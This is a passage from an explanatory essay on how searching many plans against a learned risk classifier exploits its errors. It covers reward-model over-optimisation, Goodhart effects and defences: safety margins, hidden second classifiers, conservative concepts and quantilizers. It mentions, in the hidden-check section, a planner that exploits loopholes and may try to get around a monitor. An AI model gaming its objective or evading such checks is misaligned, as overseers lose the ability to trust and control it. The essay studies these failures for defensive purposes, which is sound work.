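When the planner minimises V under independence, it minimises the sum of −ln(1 − score) over all cases, so underrating the riskiest cases lowers the sum most. Underrating a payment by 0.1 lowers it by 0.69 if the score falls from 0.9 to 0.8, but only by 0.11 if the score falls from 0.1 to 0.

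V can also be wrong because of mistakes about how violations are linked. For the twenty invoices of which exactly one was a forgery, the independence formula would give a V of 0.64 instead of 1. If the scores are correct, the formula understates V by at most 1/e, or 0.37, because it gives at least 1 − e^(−S) and the true V is at most the smaller of S and 1.

A learned model of the links has no such protection. If it wrongly predicted that violations among those invoices always coincide, it would give a V of 0.05. A planner that searches many options will favour plans where the model makes this mistake. The more flexible model may be more accurate on ordinary plans, but a search that uses it can go wrong in more ways.

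### More search can make the real result worse

So far, the extra search has made the score too optimistic without making the chosen plan worse. If the errors are normally distributed and unrelated to the true risk, the plan with the lowest score is still safer on average than a random one, as long as the plans differ in true risk. This need not hold when the errors include rare, large ones.

Suppose the true risks vary around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the errors have the same standard deviation. One version in 10,000 is a disguised fraud that is certain to break the rules, but the classifier scores it close to zero, below all the others. The average results for the chosen version are:

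| Versions compared | Score | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.69 |

The score improves all the way down the table, but the true risk falls and then rises. With 10,000 versions, the list has a 63 per cent chance of containing a fraud, and the planner always chooses the fraud if there is one.

Researchers who train language models call this pattern reward-model over-optimisation. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in 2022, using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised a language model's responses to score well on them. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and later fell.

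GPT-4o rated far fewer of the responses from Peng and colleagues' model as safe than their own cost model did. Over-optimisation could also help explain this gap, although GPT-4o may have been stricter or judged responses to harder prompts.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that without a mathematical description of how the learned objective differs from the intended one, nobody can predict when further optimisation will start to reduce performance. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. The paper is theoretical and reports no new measurements of when performance starts to fall.

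If frauds were ten times rarer, the true risk would keep falling until the planner compared about 1,000 versions, then start to rise. To rule out a fraud rate of one in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence, a designer would have to label about 30,000 random versions and find no fraud. But the designer can look for the turning point afterwards by labelling the plans chosen at several levels of search.

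### Teachers and investors with a target

People also redirect their effort when they are judged by a cutoff. No Child Left Behind, a US law of 2002, judged schools largely by how many students reached a proficiency standard. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied the law's introduction in Chicago and a similar local reform of 1996. After each, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among students in the middle of the range but not among the weakest, as we would expect if teachers concentrated on students who could plausibly reach the standard. Studies of other school systems have found mixed results on which students gain.

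The students in the middle really did score higher, so this is evidence about how a count directs effort and has little bearing on classifier errors. It applies best to a planner with a limited budget, such as one that can pay for only five supplier checks a month, because a planner that could check every payment for free would not have to choose among them.

Investors can face a limit on the probability of a large loss. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, work out mathematically what an investor would do who wants the best expected utility but must satisfy

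P(final wealth ≥ floor) ≥ 1 − α

The solution divides the possible states of the market into three groups. In good states the investor behaves much as if there were no limit. In middling states the investor insures to end exactly at the floor. The worst states, with a total probability of exactly α, stay uninsured, because they are the most expensive to insure against and the limit allows losses there. The investor pays for the insurance in the middling states by accepting less wealth in all the others, and so ends up poorer in the worst states than with no limit.

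Basak and Shapiro plot a case with a starting wealth of 1, a floor of 0.9 and an α of 1 per cent. With their values and logarithmic utility, their formulas imply a 28 per cent chance that an investor without the limit ends below the floor. The limit cuts this chance to 1 per cent, but in that 1 per cent of outcomes the investor ends with about 11 per cent less than without the limit. The average shortfall below the floor, counting zero when there is none, still falls from 0.051 to 0.0055. In this case the limit harms only someone who cares especially about the worst outcomes.

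One proposed alternative is to limit the expected loss, valued at market prices. The investor then partly insures against the worst states and ends up richer in them than with no limit. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* finds that sudden price jumps make the original problem milder, because they lead the investor to insure more fully. But an investor who underestimates the jumps fails to meet the limit.

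The investor in the original model knows every probability exactly, so better calibration would not change the result. A limit on V has the same weakness, because it ignores how many violations a bad month contains. A planner that must keep V below 1 per cent while cutting costs could save money by concentrating its violations in fewer than 1 per cent of months.

### A margin below the cutoff

A designer could lower the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.3 to allow for the search. A payment with a true risk of 0.6 would then need an error of three standard deviations to score below the cutoff. If the planner tries 20 versions, the lower cutoff reduces the chance that at least one passes from 97 per cent to under 3 per cent. With 1,000 versions, the chance is still 74 per cent.

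The margin therefore has to grow with the size of the search, though slowly if the errors are normally distributed. The largest of a million errors averages 4.9 standard deviations, about twice the average for the largest of a hundred. No margin stops a disguised fraud that scores near zero. The margin also puts more acceptable payments over the cutoff. Of those with a true risk of 0.4, 84 per cent would now be over it, up from 16 per cent.

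This remedy helps the count. It can also help when a designer sets a limit on the sum or V, but not when a planner ranks plans by either, because adding the same margin to every plan's total leaves their order unchanged.

### A second classifier outside the search

*Detect Goodhart and shut down* borrows from machine learning the idea of testing a model on data kept out of its training. The designer describes the goal in several overlapping ways, gives the planner some of these descriptions, and keeps the rest as hidden checks. For a robot that makes coffee, the planner's goal might be hot coffee on the desk within five minutes, and the hidden checks might be that the building's energy use stays normal and that nobody hears a loud noise. A plan that meets the goal but fails a hidden check suggests that the search has found a loophole.

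A second classifier can do the same for payments. If its errors are independent of the first's, it gives the version that scored 0.05 an average score of 0.3, which reveals the problem. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both classifiers were trained on the same data, the second score averages 0.10 and reveals much less.

The check also becomes less reliable as more plans are tried. Suppose the company accepts any plan that the second classifier scores below 0.2 and otherwise asks for a new one. A plan with a true risk of 0.3 passes 16 per cent of the time, so after 20 such plans the chance that at least one has passed is again 97 per cent. The post gives the same warning about reworking a goal until it passes, and adds that a planner that knows about the check may try to get around it.

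This remedy can help with all three objectives, but a classifier that scores payments one at a time can't test the links between payments assumed for V. Testing those links requires simulating or labelling whole plans. The remedy also withholds useful information from the planner. Averaging two classifiers with independent errors would cut the error from 0.1 to 0.07 and raise the average lowest score out of 100 from 0.05 to 0.12, but it would leave the designer with no independent check.

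### Concepts that reject unusual cases

A classifier usually learns a simple boundary between its positive and negative examples. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the risk of this with numbers. If 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of a concept and 4, 14 and 28 are not, "odd numbers" fits, but it also accepts −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. A conservative concept is still simple but accepts as little as possible, such as "primes between 3 and 19". A conservative concept of a normal payment might accept only amounts and methods close to those the company has used before.

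*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, explains why ordinary training falls short here. A classifier needs negative examples like the ones it will meet in use, but a search produces strange cases that were rare or absent in training. Adding some of those cases to the training data helps the classifier with them, but it still gets others wrong.

Raising the scores of unusual cases can help with all three objectives. It works particularly well with the count, because the planner can send each unusual step to a person, as Arbital suggests. It is riskier with the sum, because small increases for harmless but unfamiliar steps add up over a long plan. Arbital also warns that a powerful enough search may find dangerous cases that still qualify as conservative.

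A commenter on *Detect Goodhart and shut down* makes the more general point that rules based on what designers expect a solution to look like also exclude good solutions that nobody expected. This matters little for routine payments, but it could defeat the purpose of a system meant to find new designs.

*Learning a concept using only positive examples* gives a way to measure how unusual a planner's behaviour is. Let b(x) be the probability of plan x under ordinary practice and f(x) its probability under the planner. The planner's "bits of unnaturalness" are

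u = log₂ of the largest value of f(x)/b(x)

No plan is then more than 2ᵘ times as likely as in ordinary practice, so for any harm that is never negative,

expected harm under f ≤ 2ᵘ × expected harm under b

If ordinary practice produces 0.02 violations a month, a planner with u = 3 produces at most 0.16. The bound requires no classifier and applies to both V and the expected number of violations. But the designer must know b, and a planner that has to stay close to b may be unable to do anything new.

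The guarantee is also weaker for harm that depends on a combination of plans, such as a fraud spread over a year. Twelve independent months at 3 bits each add up to 36 bits, and a guarantee that allows a factor of 2³⁶ is too loose to be useful. Violations that count separately are easier to control, because their expected total for the year is still at most 1.92.

### Limits on search

Taylor and colleagues discuss two ways to make a planner search less hard. One is to have it accept the first plan that is good enough. This works if the planner considers ordinary plans first, but it might start with an extreme plan that also meets the target.

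The other is a quantilizer, which chooses at random from, say, the best-scoring 1 per cent of plans under some ordinary distribution. No plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under that distribution, so the earlier bound applies with 2ᵘ = 100. In the example with disguised frauds, the chance of choosing a disguised fraud is 1 per cent. The average true risk is 0.21, slightly better than the best row of the table and far below the 0.69 that comes from taking the lowest of 10,000 scores.

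If there were no frauds, the full search would have reached a risk of 0.16, and the limit would have raised that by 0.05. A designer who uses the limit has to accept the extra risk without knowing whether the frauds exist. The quantilizer also depends on the ordinary distribution. As Taylor and colleagues point out, that distribution has to be safe to sample from, yet a random choice from its top 1 per cent must be likely to accomplish the task.

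Limiting the search helps most with the total score and the chance of any violation when the danger is a rare plan that the classifier badly misjudges. It helps less with the number of cases over the cutoff. If 16 per cent of the versions of a payment with a true risk of 0.6 score below the cutoff, the lowest-scoring 1 per cent are all below it, so none of them is counted even though each still has a true risk of 0.6.
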